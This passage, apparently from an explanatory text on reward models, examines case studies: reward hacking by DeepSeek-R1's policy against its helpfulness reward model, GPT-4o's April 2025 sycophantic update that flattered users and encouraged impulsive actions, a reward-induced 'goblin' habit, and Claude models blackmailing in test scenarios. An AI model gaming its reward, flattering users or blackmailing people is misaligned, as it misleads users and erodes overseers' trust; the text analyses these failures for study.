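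For GPT-5, OpenAI later used a different way to combine helpfulness and safety, described in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). The reward penalises unsafe outputs in proportion to their severity and gives credit for helpful answers, including safe alternatives to what the user asked for. A graded penalty avoids the sudden jump in Llama 2's rule, but the scorer must judge how serious a harm is as well as whether one is present. The paper reports safer answers to requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and more helpful answers overall. Its controlled experiments are better evidence for the method than its production comparison of GPT-5 with the older o3, because those two models differ in many other ways.

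### A helpfulness reward model in DeepSeek-R1

In the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes reward hacking during training with its helpfulness reward model. A graph shows the reward rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, falls. This pattern resembles the over-optimisation curves from simulations. DeepSeek attributes it to the policy exploiting systematic errors in the reward model.

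The graph supports this explanation but doesn't prove it. Codeforces measures programming ability, whereas the reward model scores helpfulness, so the policy could have become more helpful in conversation while getting worse at programming. Human ratings of the same checkpoints would show whether helpfulness had also fallen.

DeepSeek's concern about reward hacking influenced the rest of its training. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, reports that the company avoided neural reward models for R1-Zero, an earlier version, because the model might exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. The company instead used fixed rules to check the accuracy and format of answers. It also gave up on reward models that score individual reasoning steps, partly for the same reason.

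Fixed rules can't judge responses to most open-ended requests, so DeepSeek used reward models to score helpfulness and safety in the last stage of R1's training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, argues that this was feasible only because earlier stages had established the model's reasoning skills.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning its responses were too geared towards pleasing users. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

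OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. A few days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that the company trains its models with several weighted reward signals, and that the GPT‑4o update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

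The update also included newer data and changes to memory, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, and OpenAI's "early assessment" was that they may have caused the problem in combination. In a made-up example of how this can happen, a candid answer and a flattering one are equally likely before training, and the KL weight is 0.1. The primary signal scores the candid answer 0.6 higher, while the feedback signal scores the flattering answer 0.8 higher. One change gives the feedback signal 30% of the total weight. Another, such as new training data, reduces the candid answer's lead on the primary signal from 0.6 to 0.2.

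| Changes made | Candid answer's lead in the combined score | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.2% |
| Feedback signal added | 0.18 | 14% |
| Primary signal's lead reduced | 0.20 | 12% |
| Both | −0.10 | 73% |

Tested separately, each change would appear to increase flattery only modestly, but together they make flattery the most common response. The primary signal still scores candid answers higher than flattering ones in every row.

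Because OpenAI restored the whole previous model, the return to normal behaviour shows that something in the update caused the sycophancy, but not that the feedback signal did. OpenAI would have to retrain the updated model without that signal, keeping everything else the same, to test this, and it has not published such a comparison. It has also not explained how it turned user ratings into scores for new responses during training, a step that normally requires a model that predicts the ratings.

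### The tests that missed the sycophancy

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of ability and behaviour generally gave good results. Its safety evaluations focused mainly on direct harm by malicious users, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that agreed too readily with ordinary users. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release process did not include a test for sycophancy.

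The company also A/B tested the update with a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the test relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. If people tend to approve of flattery, these ratings will favour a sycophantic model in both training and testing. The safety experiments that used one cost model for both training and evaluation have the same weakness.

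Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had not identified sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because the user results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when other measurements look good.

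### A reward for a "Nerdy" personality

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a much less serious habit to a specific reward. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company later found that 66.7% of these mentions came from users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses. Nerdy responses therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as other responses.

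OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward for playful language. To check whether the reward was responsible, the company compared the rewards given to answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". Answers with these words tended to receive higher rewards in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI concluded that it had unknowingly rewarded creature metaphors.

Even a small scoring bonus could produce an effect of this size. Under the KL-penalised objective, a bonus equal to the KL weight β (for example, 0.01) makes a rare feature about 2.7 times as common, which is close to a 175% increase. This calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum and nothing else changes, so it can't be used to estimate the actual bonus.

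OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit spread beyond it. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI thinks later training reinforced the habit because it reused the models' own answers as examples. Many of the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5 contained "goblin" or "gremlin", and GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 even though it never had a Nerdy personality. Removing a faulty scorer may therefore not be enough if its effects remain in the training data. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words from the data.

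This case is stronger evidence about a scorer than the GPT-4o case, because OpenAI directly examined which answers the reward scored higher and tracked the habit through training. But it isn't a controlled experiment. Answers with creature words might also have been more playful in other ways, and OpenAI has not reported retraining the same model without the reward. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it calculated the reward, so we can't tell whether the fault lay in the scorer's training data or its instructions.

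Bad behaviour after training can come mainly from the pre-trained model rather than from misaligned rewards. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considered two explanations for harmful actions, including blackmail, by Claude models in test scenarios. Either the rewards in later training had accidentally encouraged the behaviour, or it came from the pre-trained model and later training had failed to discourage it enough. Anthropic now believes the second explanation is largely correct. In such a case, even a scorer that rates every response in its training data correctly could leave the behaviour in place if those data contain too few situations where it occurs.
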